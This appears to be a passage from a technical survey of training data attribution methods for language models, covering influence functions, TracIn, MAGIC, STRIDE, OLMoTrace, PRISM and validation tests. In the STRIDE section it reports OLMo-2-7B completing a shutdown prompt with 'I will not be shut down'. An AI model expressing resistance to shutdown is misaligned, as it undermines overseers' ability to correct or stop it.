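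K-FAC relies on the simple form of the gradient in a linear layer, where the entry for each weight is an input times an output gradient. In language models, the Gauss–Newton curvature for a pair of weights is the average product of their two gradient entries. That makes it an average of four numbers multiplied together: two inputs and two output gradients. K-FAC simplifies these averages in three steps:

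1. It ignores the curvature between weights in different layers, which leaves one block of the matrix for each layer. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the block still has 256 trillion entries.
2. It assumes that a layer's inputs are unrelated to its output gradients. Each average then splits into an average product of inputs, stored in a matrix A, and an average product of output gradients, stored in a matrix S. Together, A and S have 32 million entries.
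3. It inverts A and S separately. If V is the layer's query gradient, arranged with one row per output and one column per input, the corrected gradient is S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

To estimate A and S, researchers run the model on training text, but they calculate the output gradients using next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. Using the real next tokens would give a different matrix with less useful properties.

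The assumption in step 2 can be quite wrong. Suppose a layer has one weight and two equally common cases, one with input 2 and output gradient 1, the other with input 1 and output gradient 2. The weight's gradient is 2 both times, so the curvature is 2² = 4. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input, 2.5, by the average squared output gradient, also 2.5, and gets 6.25, which would make influence scores 36% too low.

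### EK-FAC

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC), which George and colleagues (2018) introduced, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along them directly:

1. It finds the main directions of A and of S, called eigenvectors. In the layer above, each matrix has 4,000 of them, and pairing them gives 16 million directions for the layer's 16 million weights.
2. It goes through the data again and averages the squared gradient along each of these directions. In the one-weight example, this gives the correct curvature of 4.
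3. For each query, it rotates the gradient into these directions, divides each entry by the measured curvature plus λ, and rotates the result back.

The second step also helps with a problem specific to text. A passage's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. If the gradients of 512 tokens were unrelated, the curvature would be 512 times that of one token, but if they were identical, it would be 512² times as large. For real text, the factor is in between and differs by direction. Grosse and colleagues calculated A and S as if the tokens were unrelated, then used the gradients of whole passages in the second step.

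Storing the results of EK-FAC takes more space than the model itself. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* that it needs three extra numbers per weight in a square layer and 5.25 in an MLP layer, where one side is four times as wide as the other. Grosse and colleagues scored only the MLP weights to save effort, so they may have missed influence that passes through attention.

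In their tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. It is less clear how much the eigenvalue correction matters. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from it with compressed gradients, so they used K-FAC.

### Getting through the training data

Even when estimating the curvature takes little compute, every candidate example needs its own gradient. Grosse and colleagues point out that computing these gradients for a whole training set would cost as much as training the model, which in 2023 meant millions of dollars.

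One of the two ways they tried to get around this was to score only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. But this misses cases where a model generalises between texts with few words in common, which may be the most interesting ones. Bao and colleagues instead chose candidates by similarity of meaning, which loosens the restriction but does not remove it.

The other way was to calculate each training gradient once, score it against many queries and then discard it, but all the query gradients had to fit in memory. A layer's gradient is the sum of one table per token, each made by multiplying a list of output gradients by a list of inputs, so a short query's gradient contains much less information than its size suggests. Grosse and colleagues kept only the 32 most important tables for each layer, stored as pairs of lists. For a 4,000 by 4,000 layer, this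 took 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The scores hardly changed, and hundreds of queries fitted in memory.

### Random projection

Other methods compress the training gradients too, so that researchers can store and reuse them for later queries. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a large random matrix to turn it into a much shorter list of numbers. Dot products between these lists stay close to those between the original gradients, and the Hessian becomes correspondingly smaller.

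The random matrix can be enormous. Compressing the gradient of one 4,000 by 4,000 layer to 4,096 numbers requires a matrix with about 66 billion entries. As Deng and colleagues explain, LoGra avoids this by compressing the layer's inputs and output gradients separately. Reducing each from 4,000 numbers to 64 still produces 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, but the two random matrices together have only 512,000 entries. K-FAC then works as before on the smaller lists.

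TrackStar also compresses the gradients. It estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients of both training examples and queries, uses that estimate to correct the gradients, and scales them all to the same length. The scaling stops a few very large gradients from dominating every ranking, but the score then predicts only which examples matter more than others, not the size of their effects.

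Projection can lose the information the Hessian was meant to provide. In the two-weight example, suppose we compress each gradient to a single number by adding its two entries and dividing by √2. The compressed curvature is 50.5, the average of 100 and 1, and it applies to both examples. The scores of A and B become 0.198 and 0.0198, so A again scores ten times higher than B. Real projections keep thousands of numbers per layer and lose much less information, but they still ignore any curvature outside the directions they keep.

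### Factorised gradients and current software

Some of the savings require no approximation. dattri-LLM, the software by Liu and colleagues, can store a layer's inputs and output gradients for each token without multiplying them to form the full weight gradient. In the six-weight layer from the first worked example, the training example had the input (1, 2, 0.5) and the output gradient (0.1, −0.2). Suppose a query has the input (2, 0, 1) and the output gradient (0.3, 0.1). Forming both six-number weight gradients and taking their dot product gives 0.025. Multiplying the dot product of the inputs, 2.5, by the dot product of the output gradients, 0.01, gives the same result.

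For longer texts, the software has to do this for every pair of tokens, so the shortcut eventually becomes slower than multiplying out. The separate lists also save space only for shorter texts, up to 2,000 tokens in a 4,000 by 4,000 layer and up to 32 tokens after compression to 64 by 64. dattri-LLM estimates the resources both options need for each layer and operation, then uses the one that needs fewer.

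Liu and colleagues compared four software packages on Alibaba's Qwen models, using four H200 GPUs with 141 GB of memory each. The results for EK-FAC were:

| Software | Curvature calculated from | Passages per second, 3-billion-weight model | Largest model completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | compressed gradients | 116 | 110 billion weights |
| LogIX | compressed gradients | 25.6 | 32 billion |
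| Bergson | full gradients | 1 | 7 billion |
| Kronfluence | full gradients | 1 | 3 billion |

Compression, rather than better software, explains part of the gap with Bergson and Kronfluence. The fairest comparison is with LogIX, which used the same compression but had to fit a whole copy of the model on each GPU.

The 110-billion-weight run shows that influence functions can be applied to models of that size, but it covered only four queries and 512 passages of 512 tokens each. At its speed of 5.6 passages per second, those four GPUs would take about 11 years to score a trillion tokens. A developer with thousands of GPUs could do it in days, but anyone else has to use a sample of the training data.

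### Assumptions that large networks break

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, that there is only one minimum, and that the Hessian has an inverse. Large networks usually satisfy none of these conditions.

Developers generally stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or to avoid overfitting. Suppose training on 2, 4 and 9 stops when the weight is 4, before it reaches the mean of 5, where the loss is lowest. If training then continues without the 9, the weight ends at 3, a change of −1. That change combines the increase of 1 from finishing the training with the decrease of 2 from removing the 9.

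Large networks also have many minima. If a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, every pair with the right sum is equally good, and the starting point determines where training ends. The formula describes only a small move from the model's current weights, but retraining may end at very different ones. The same example shows why the Hessian has no inverse. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero.

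Koh and Liang got good results from a network that broke these assumptions. It had 2,616 weights and had not finished training, but the predicted and actual effects of removing its 100 most influential images had a correlation of 0.86. However, they retrained it from its existing weights rather than from scratch, which made it much less likely to end up at a different minimum.

Most models in use have gone through fine-tuning, a further round of training on different data, and the basic formula covers only one round. Bao and colleagues extended it by correcting the example's gradient twice, first with the curvature from the original training and then with the curvature from fine-tuning. Their method assumes that fine-tuning keeps the weights close to their values at the end of the original training.

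### What the formula estimates instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between the formula's estimate and retraining from scratch into five parts:

| Part | Cause |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | The formula starts from the trained weights, while retraining starts from random ones |
| Proximity gap | Damping keeps the weights close to their trained values |
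| Non-convergence gap | Retraining includes the effect of training for longer |
| Linearisation error | The formula assumes that effects grow in proportion to the change in an example's weight |
| Solver error | LiSSA and similar methods only approximate H⁻¹q |

They measured all five in classifiers, image compressors and a small language model. The three gaps accounted for most of the difference, while the two errors were usually at least ten times smaller. Linearisation error rose sharply when they removed many examples at once, as in the attempt to remove both the 4 and the 9.

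Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula gives a good answer to a different question. They call the quantity that it estimates the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To calculate it directly, they start from the trained model and look for new weights that minimise the sum of three terms:

- how far the model's predictions on the training data have moved from its current ones
- minus the loss on the removed example, multiplied by its share of the data, 1/n
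- λ/2 times the squared distance from the current weights

The first term is a Bregman divergence, a measure of difference based on the loss function. It replaces the original training targets with the model's own predictions, so the trained weights minimize this term even if training stopped early. This removes the effect of extra training, which would otherwise be mixed with the effect of the example.

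They then compared influence estimates with three kinds of ground truth for networks trained on a tenth of the MNIST digits. The correlations were:

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

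The table covers only 20 random images per network, removed one at a time, so most of the values in the first two columns could be due to chance. Removing one random image also has a tiny effect, which variation between training runs can easily hide. The table is therefore strong evidence that the formula matches the PBRF, but weaker evidence about how badly the formula predicts retraining on average.

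Later researchers have largely accepted this account. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss–Newton formula as the exact influence for the PBRF rather than an approximation of the original formula. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the original's unrealistic assumptions.

For a language model, the PBRF describes what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to do slightly worse on one document while keeping its other predictions and its weights almost the same. The leave-one-out effect is the change that would result from training the model without that document. The two can differ a lot if the document changed the course of training, for example by helping the model develop a skill that later learning depended on. Grosse and colleagues expect their influence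 scores to miss such effects.

Memorised text is another difficult case. If a model predicts a document almost perfectly, the document's loss and gradient are both close to zero. Deng and colleagues cite the criticism that influence functions therefore rank such examples as unimportant. With damping, a memorised document could have a score near zero even if retraining without it would remove the text from the model.

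The formula also requires only the final weights and a text, so it can score any text, including one written after training ended. For such a text, the score estimates what adding it to the training data would do. A high score is therefore not evidence that a document was in the training data. An auditor or rights holder would have to establish that separately.

### A sum over all the weights

An influence score is the sum, over all weights, of the curvature-corrected query gradient times the training example's gradient. In a model with 8 billion weights, this sum can be large even if every product is tiny.

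Suppose each product is about one millionth in size and has a random sign. The sum of 8 billion of them would typically be about 0.09 in either direction. If the products also had a slight positive bias, averaging one ten-thousandth of their size, that would add 0.8 to the total. The influence would be obvious from the full sum but not from any small part of it; across a million weights, for example, the random variation would be ten times as large as the total bias.

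Because K-FAC and EK-FAC treat layers as independent, researchers can split an influence score by layer. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports that influence was spread about evenly over the layers on average, but was often more concentrated for individual queries. A layer's part of the score measures how much the query's and the document's gradients overlap there at the end of training, not where the model stored what it learnt from the document.

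Influence scores can also be split by token, with a similar limitation. The gradient at one token depends on the tokens before and after it, so Grosse and colleagues warn that the token with the largest contribution may not be the one whose removal would matter most. They used these contributions to find the relevant passage in a long document, but found little meaning in whether a single token's contribution was positive or negative.

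## Other ways to trace outputs to training data

Influence functions work from a finished model and require an estimate of the curvature of its loss. Other methods follow the training run, replace the curvature with something easier to measure, or search the training text without using the model's weights. A few require a model built for tracing.

### Adding up the training steps

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn. In its ideal form, TracIn records a query's loss before and after every training step and credits each change to the example used in that step. An example's score is the total fall in the query's loss over all the steps that used it, so the scores of all the examples add up to the fall in the loss over the whole of training.

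Measuring this directly would mean choosing the query before training starts, so TracIn estimates it afterwards. For a small step, the fall in the query's loss is roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the example's gradient and the query's gradient. Developers rarely save the weights after every step, but they do save occasional copies, called checkpoints. The practical version of TracIn adds up the estimates at these checkpoints:

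score = Σ ηᵢ (gᵢ · qᵢ)

Here gᵢ and qᵢ are the gradients of the example's loss and the query's loss at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the learning rate.

Pruthi and colleagues argue that TracIn handles copies better than leave-one-out does. Each of the 20 documents that state the same fact can get credit for lowering the loss, even though removing any one of them would change nothing. However, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* points out that two identical examples would almost certainly get different ideal TracIn scores, because the model trained on them at different moments. The checkpoint version gives them the same score.

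To test TracIn, Pruthi and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, while the top 20% of the ranking from influence functions contained less than half. Both methods used only the network's last layer. TracIn is therefore a good quick check for mislabelled or strange data, but finding such data is a different task from finding the source of a particular output.

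TracIn's results depend on which checkpoints it uses. In the CIFAR-10 test, the 30th checkpoint revealed more mislabelled deer and frogs, and the 150th revealed more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learnt these classes at different times. In a test on handwritten digits, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than those from the last checkpoint, where the gradients were small. Yet *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers often use only the last checkpoint to save computation. TracIn then becomes the dot product of two gradients, which overstates the influence of examples with unusually large gradients.

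### Differentiating through training

TracIn ignores what later training does to an example's effect. Take again the one-weight model that starts at 0 and moves halfway to a target at each step. Training on example A (target 1) and then example B (target 0) takes the weight to 0.5 and back to 0.25. If the loss is half the squared distance from the target, this corresponds to a learning rate of 0.5. For a query with target 1, the scores are:

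| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the query's loss at the example's own step | 0.375 | −0.156 |
| TracIn estimate, using the weight before each step | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Estimate that includes later steps | 0.188 | −0.188 |
| True rise in the query's loss if training skips the example | 0.219 | −0.156 |

TracIn greatly overstates the effect of removing A, because training on B undid half of A's effect. Unrolled differentiation accounts for this by tracking how each later update alters the change an example made to the weights. A moved the weight by 0.5, and the step on B multiplied that change by 1 minus the learning rate times the curvature, which is 0.5, leaving 0.25. Multiplying this by the size of the query's final gradient, 0.75, gives an estimate of 0.188.

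In a network, each later step multiplies the change by a matrix:

effect of removal ≈ η qᵀ (I − η_T H_T) … (I − η_(t+1) H_(t+1)) g

Here g is the example's gradient at step t, when the model trained on it, and η is the learning rate at that step. H is the curvature at each later step, I is the identity matrix, and q is the query's gradient at the end of training.

A long run would need thousands of these matrices. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduced a version called SOURCE that needs less computation. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as stable within each one. SOURCE can then raise a few matrices to a power instead of multiplying by thousands of different ones.

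Following the run also avoids the huge scores that influence functions can produce in flat directions. Suppose an example contributes a constant gradient of 1 to a weight for 20 steps, with a learning rate of 0.1. If the curvature is 0.01, an influence function without damping gives an effect of 1 / 0.01 = 100, as if training had continued until the weight settled. In 20 steps, the example can move the weight by only about 2. SOURCE is therefore a better choice than an influence function when training stopped early, or when the timing of the example in training matters.

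*MAGIC* presents a method of the same name that exactly calculates the effect of a small change in an example's weight in the training loss. It works backwards from the end of the training run, reloading or recomputing the model's state at each step and finding how much each example in the batch contributed. One backward pass scores every training example. When the researchers dropped a random 1% of the data and retrained, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a fine-tuned language model. The predictions got worse as they dropped more data, up to 20%, because the method still assumes that effects grow in proportion to the change.

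Each query needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For the image classifier, that pass took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, but for a model that cost millions of dollars to train, a single query would cost several times that. If only one document is suspected, retraining once without it takes less compute. MAGIC makes most sense when any of many examples could be responsible and the training run is short, as in fine-tuning.

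MAGIC also requires a training run that the developer can repeat exactly. Training must be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect of that change. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. A few hundred steps of ordinary training first can fix this, but the scores then cover only the data used after those steps.

### How errors build up along the run

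The formula for unrolled differentiation above describes plain gradient descent. Most developers use AdamW, an optimiser that averages past gradients and scales the step for each weight separately. To measure the effect of this mismatch, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, removed single examples from single training steps and repeated the rest of each run. They then compared the true effects with predictions from the usual formula and from a new one that follows AdamW. The rank correlations included:

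| Model | Learning rate | Usual formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image classifier | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from assuming that effects are proportional to the size of the change. In the image classifiers, this error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run. The AdamW formula ranked examples within a batch almost perfectly when they were used just before the end of the run. An example from early in a long run with a high learning rate is therefore the hardest to trace, and much of a language model's original training data fits that description.

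The same trade-off applies to choosing training data during a run, where looking further ahead includes more of an example's effect but also more error. When Deng and colleagues predicted each example's effect a fixed number of steps ahead, the best horizon was 5 steps at the highest learning rate they tried and 25 at the lowest. Their largest model had about 1 billion weights, and they did not test MAGIC, which can follow the actual optimiser.

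### Averaging over nearby weights

In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid computing the curvature of the loss by measuring the losses on a training example and on the query at many sets of weights close to the trained ones. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together across these sets, more training on the example should lower the loss on the query.

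They give each set of weights a probability that falls as its training loss rises and as it gets further from the trained weights. Increasing an example's share in the loss makes the sets that predict it badly less likely. The query's average loss then changes at a rate equal to minus the covariance of the two losses:

influence = −Cov(loss on the example, loss on the query)

Suppose there are only two sets of weights, both equally likely. The example's loss is 1 under the first set and 3 under the second, and the query's loss is 2 under the first and 4 under the second. The covariance between the two losses is 1, so raising the example's weight in the loss by 0.1 should lower the query's average loss by 0.1. With that change, the probability of the second set falls from 50% to 45%, and the query's average loss falls from 3 to 2.90.

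To sample nearby weights, Kreer and colleagues continue training from the finished model, adding random noise at each step and pulling the weights back towards their starting point. At each sampled point, they run the model on every candidate example and query and record the losses. The method works for any network that can be trained with gradients, while EK-FAC handles only certain types of layer. It also scores every pair of tokens at once. In Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, strongly linked pairs included "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three".

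With 400 candidate passages and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models. EK-FAC was about five times faster on small image classifiers. The Bayesian method was about as accurate as EK-FAC on CIFAR-10, but it did worse on a language model with 14 million weights, probably because sampling is harder there.

In slides with the same title for the ICLR conference, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the method's current limits at 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion weights. They also list the choice of settings as an open problem. Settings such as the strength of the pull are part of the definition of influence, so changing them changes the quantity being measured as well as the accuracy. The method is best suited to a few queries, or to questions about single tokens, once another method has narrowed down the candidates.

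### Training on the output

The influence score qᵀH⁻¹g stays the same if the example and the query swap places. A researcher can therefore train the model on the output and see which training examples it now predicts differently. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, do this in three steps:

1. They train one copy of the model for ten steps to make the output more likely.
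2. They train another copy for ten steps to make the output less likely.
3. They run both copies on every training example and rank the examples by the difference in loss.

The updates are smaller for weights that strongly affect predictions on the training data, which limits what else the copies forget. The method needs no gradients for individual training examples. But each query requires running two copies over the whole training set, which takes roughly two-thirds as much computation as one pass of training.

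Berdoz and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and 2 million tokens of literature. They judged each tracing method by taking one training step on the examples it ranked highest and measuring how much the output's probability changed. On Wikipedia, the top example from BM25, a standard text search, changed the probability by 159% on average, compared with 134% for their method. With the top three examples, their method changed it more, by 101% compared with 91% for BM25. On literature, their method's lead was much larger with 20 examples, 471% compared with 104%, perhaps because an author's style comes from many passages that share few words.

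The researchers also retrained the literature model without the 20, 50 or 100 examples that each method ranked highest. Removing the examples their method chose raised the loss on the output more than removing those chosen by other methods, but they tested only four outputs. Their ranking ignores whether a loss rose or fell, so it can't separate examples that made the output more likely from those that made it less likely. The method is a reasonable option for a small model when the goal is to trace style as well as facts.

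### Steering the activations

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) learns small corrections to the model's outputs, calculated from its activations at one layer, instead of estimating changes to the weights. It assigns each training example to several random groups and learns one correction per group. Each correction has to improve predictions on its own group without changing predictions on other examples. For a new query, it applies each correction separately and records how much the loss falls.

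Finding the responsible examples is then like decoding the codes in a diffusion ensemble. Suppose there are four groups and each example belongs to two of them. If only the corrections for groups 1 and 2 help with a query, the simplest explanation is the example that belongs to both. In the largest setting, STRIDE uses 1,000 groups for about 11.4 million examples. It can recover individual scores from so few measurements only if a small number of examples matter and their effects add up. The effects of the 20 documents that state the same fact don't add up, and a general skill such as grammar probably depends on too many examples.

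STRIDE took 9.9 hours on one graphics processor for a model with 1.38 billion weights. Among the methods tested on original training data, its scores correlated best with the results of retraining, but the correlation was only 0.16 to 0.18 across four model sizes. One likely reason for the low correlation is that the corrections measure the effect of fitting a group better and are not fitted to retrained models. That effect may differ from the effect of leaving the group out of training.

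In one example, OLMo-2-7B completed a prompt about humans trying to shut it down with "I will not be shut down". STRIDE traced this to advice for federal contractors on government shutdowns. The advice may have influenced the output or may just share a phrase with it, and only retraining could show which. STRIDE is therefore better for finding candidate examples in a large dataset than for determining which of them were responsible for an output.

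### Searching the training text

Text search compares the output with the training data without using the model. BM25 ranks training documents by the words they share with the output, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for document length. Exact matching finds passages that appear word for word in both the output and the training data.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, apply exact matching to the full training data of the OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system works as follows:

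1. It finds the longest match that starts at each token of the output, then drops any match contained in a longer one.
2. It keeps the matches made up of the rarest combinations of tokens, about 23 for a response of average length.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25.

The search is fast because an index lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows it. Places where the same phrase occurs are therefore next to each other. If the full phrase doesn't occur, its longest partial match is next to where the phrase would have been. Searching a sorted list of 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 comparisons. OLMoTrace takes 4.5 seconds per response on average, without a graphics processor.

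When OLMo generated the claim that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data. This proves that the text was available to the model, which an influence score cannot do. A long, unusual match is also good evidence of copying, though the model may have copied from a different document that contains the same passage. Like other kinds of similarity, a match does not show that a document caused the output, and Liu and colleagues warn that users should not even treat the documents as supporting evidence for the output.

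The lack of a match also proves little, because a model can learn a fact from a paraphrase or from a text in another language. Small edits make the source harder to find as well. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source highly. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share. Text search is still the best first step for anyone with the full training data, but most developers keep theirs private.

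### Building traceability into the model

Diffusion ensembles make it possible to leave out a single image exactly. For language models, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, propose a design called PRISM, which they developed partly at the company Guide Labs. PRISM keeps the usual transformer layers but changes how the model turns its final hidden state into a prediction. It compares the hidden state with thousands of learned patterns, called prototypes, and keeps only the most similar ones. The score for each possible next token is then a sum:

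token scores = Wr + Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ)

Here pᵢ is a prototype, aᵢ is its similarity to the hidden state, and W is the matrix that converts hidden states into token scores. The remainder r is what the prototypes don't explain. Extra terms in the training loss pull each prototype towards hidden states from real text, and pull those states towards their nearest prototype.

One small PRISM model was given the text "it can be fixed with a little" to complete. A prototype for set phrases supported "bit", one for practical actions supported "help", and another supported "love" and "care". Users can look up the training passages that most activate each prototype.

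After training on 10 billion tokens from one dataset, PRISM models scored 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points below ordinary models on average at the three smaller sizes, and about the same at 1.6 billion weights. On another dataset, the largest PRISM model scored 2.4 points lower and needed 50 billion tokens to match the ordinary model trained on 10 billion. The prototypes added only 1.7% to the number of weights at that size and slowed training by about 3%.

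A prototype identifies a neighbourhood of examples rather than a single one. The largest model had 16,384 prototypes, with 32 active at each token, so the average prototype would be active about 20 million times over 10 billion tokens. Ley and colleagues can still rank individual passages by calculating influence scores for the prototypes alone. Storing each training token's active prototypes in advance made this 470 times faster than EK-FAC on a small model. The rankings overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's, but the researchers did not check them by retraining.

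The prototypes also cover only the last step of the computation. Knowledge in the earlier layers is as distributed as in any other transformer, and removing a document could change which prototypes become active. Adding prototypes to a finished model worked less well than training with them from the start, so PRISM is an option for developers planning a new model but not for auditors of an existing one.

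### Choosing a method

| Method | Question answered | Access needed | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Which examples lowered the query's loss during training? | Checkpoints and training data | One gradient per example at each checkpoint | Ignores curvature and later training |
| SOURCE | How would giving an example less weight change the final model? | Checkpoints, training data and settings | Gradients and curvature for each segment | Treats each segment as uniform |
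| MAGIC | How would this particular model change with slightly different data? | A repeatable training run | 3–5 training runs per query | Too expensive for large models |
| Bayesian influence functions | Which losses move together near the trained weights? | Weights and candidate examples | Many passes over the candidates | Results depend on sampling and settings |
| Bidirectional optimisation | Which examples' losses move after training on the output? | Weights and training data | Two passes over the data per query | Doesn't separate help from harm |
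| STRIDE | Which few examples best explain the effects of many groups? | Weights, activations and training data | About 10 hours on one processor at 1.38 billion weights | Weak match with retraining |
| BM25 and OLMoTrace | Which documents share words with the output? | Full training text | Seconds per output with OLMoTrace, after indexing | Doesn't show cause |
| PRISM | Which neighbourhoods of training text support a token? | A model trained with prototypes | Up to 2.4 points of accuracy with equal training | Covers only the last step of the computation |

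## Checking whether an attribution is right

An attribution method ranks the training examples for any query, even one it handles badly. The top examples often look convincing just because they resemble the query. To check a ranking, researchers need cases where they know the right answer or can find it by retraining. They mainly use planted facts with known sources, retraining without the top-ranked examples, and the linear datamodeling score. For individual documents, planted facts are the clearest check and the datamodeling score is the least clear.

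### Planted facts

Researchers can invent facts, write documents that state them and train a model on those documents. The model can't have learnt the facts anywhere else, so a good attribution method should rank these documents above the rest of the training data. Precision is the share of the top-ranked documents that are true sources, and recall is the share of the true sources that appear among the top-ranked documents. If a fact has 20 sources and six of them are in the top ten, precision is 60% and recall is 30%.

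*DataDignity* (2026) introduces FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 invented articles in the style of Wikipedia. It includes documents that cover the same topics but lack the crucial fact, to catch methods that rely on topic or wording. Earlier tests used real facts. For example, *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) introduced FTRACE-TREX, a dataset that counts every training sentence expressing the query's fact as a true source. However, other documents may also have contributed to what a model learned about a real fact.

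Knowing where a fact came from doesn't establish how much each source affected the model. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models that process tables of data, distinguishes a training example's recorded origin from the effect of removing the example. A document can be a true source of a fact even if the model would know the fact without it. Tests with planted facts also reveal little about attribution for skills such as grammar, which have no short list of sources.

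### Retraining without the top-ranked examples

In a removal test, researchers delete the examples that a method ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how much the output changes. They also need to repeat the test with the same number of randomly chosen examples, because losing any data may do some harm.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe a test in *Bergson*, a paper on attribution software. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 130 million tokens, mostly about biosecurity, then removed the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest and retrained. The loss on biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%. This is strong evidence that the chosen tokens mattered as a group, but there were about 13 million of them, so the test gives little evidence about any single token.

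*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes a related measure, the brittleness test, which counts how many top-ranked examples must be removed before a prediction changes. Ilyas and colleagues used this idea to search for the smallest group of images whose removal would cause a mistake.

A method can fail a removal test even when its ranking is right. If 20 documents state the same fact and the method's top ten are all among them, removing those ten leaves ten others, and the retrained model still gets the fact right. Researchers should therefore test removing groups of several sizes. A method can also pass by selecting generally useful text whose removal makes the model worse at everything. Testing the retrained model on unrelated queries would reveal this.

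### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues (2023), who developed TRAK, also introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It tests whether attribution scores predict what happens when a model trains on random parts of the data:

1. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time.
2. They train a model on each subset and record its output for the query.
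3. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. They calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the outputs. It is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

For example, suppose a method gives documents A, B, C and D scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0 for the query about Angela Merkel's mother tongue:

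| Subset | Sum of scores | Probability of "German" after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 0.7 |
| A and C | 5 | 0.8 |
| B and D | 2 | 0.3 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.2 |

The method ranks the subsets correctly except that it swaps the top two, so the LDS is 0.8. Real tests use many more subsets. For instance, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) trained an image classifier from scratch on each of 100 random halves of the training data.

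Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times to compare four methods on 50 queries:

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

The other three methods need less computation than MAGIC but lose most of its accuracy.

Random variation between training runs lowers the LDS even for a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for the size of this effect:

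measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of training runs averaged for each subset, and λ is the variance from random choices in training divided by the variance from the choice of subset. For a small image classifier, λ was typically 3.43, so a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, λ was 0.39, and the corresponding scores are 0.85 and 0.96. Scores from different experiments are therefore hard to compare unless both λ and R are similar. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from two runs per subset and correct for it, which let them reproduce the usual five-run scores with one-half to one-fifth as many retrainings.

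A larger problem is that the LDS adds up individual scores. *RL-IF* (2026) points out that this assumes the examples' effects are roughly additive. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that training sets can have the same individual scores even when their examples interact differently, and the LDS can't distinguish between them.

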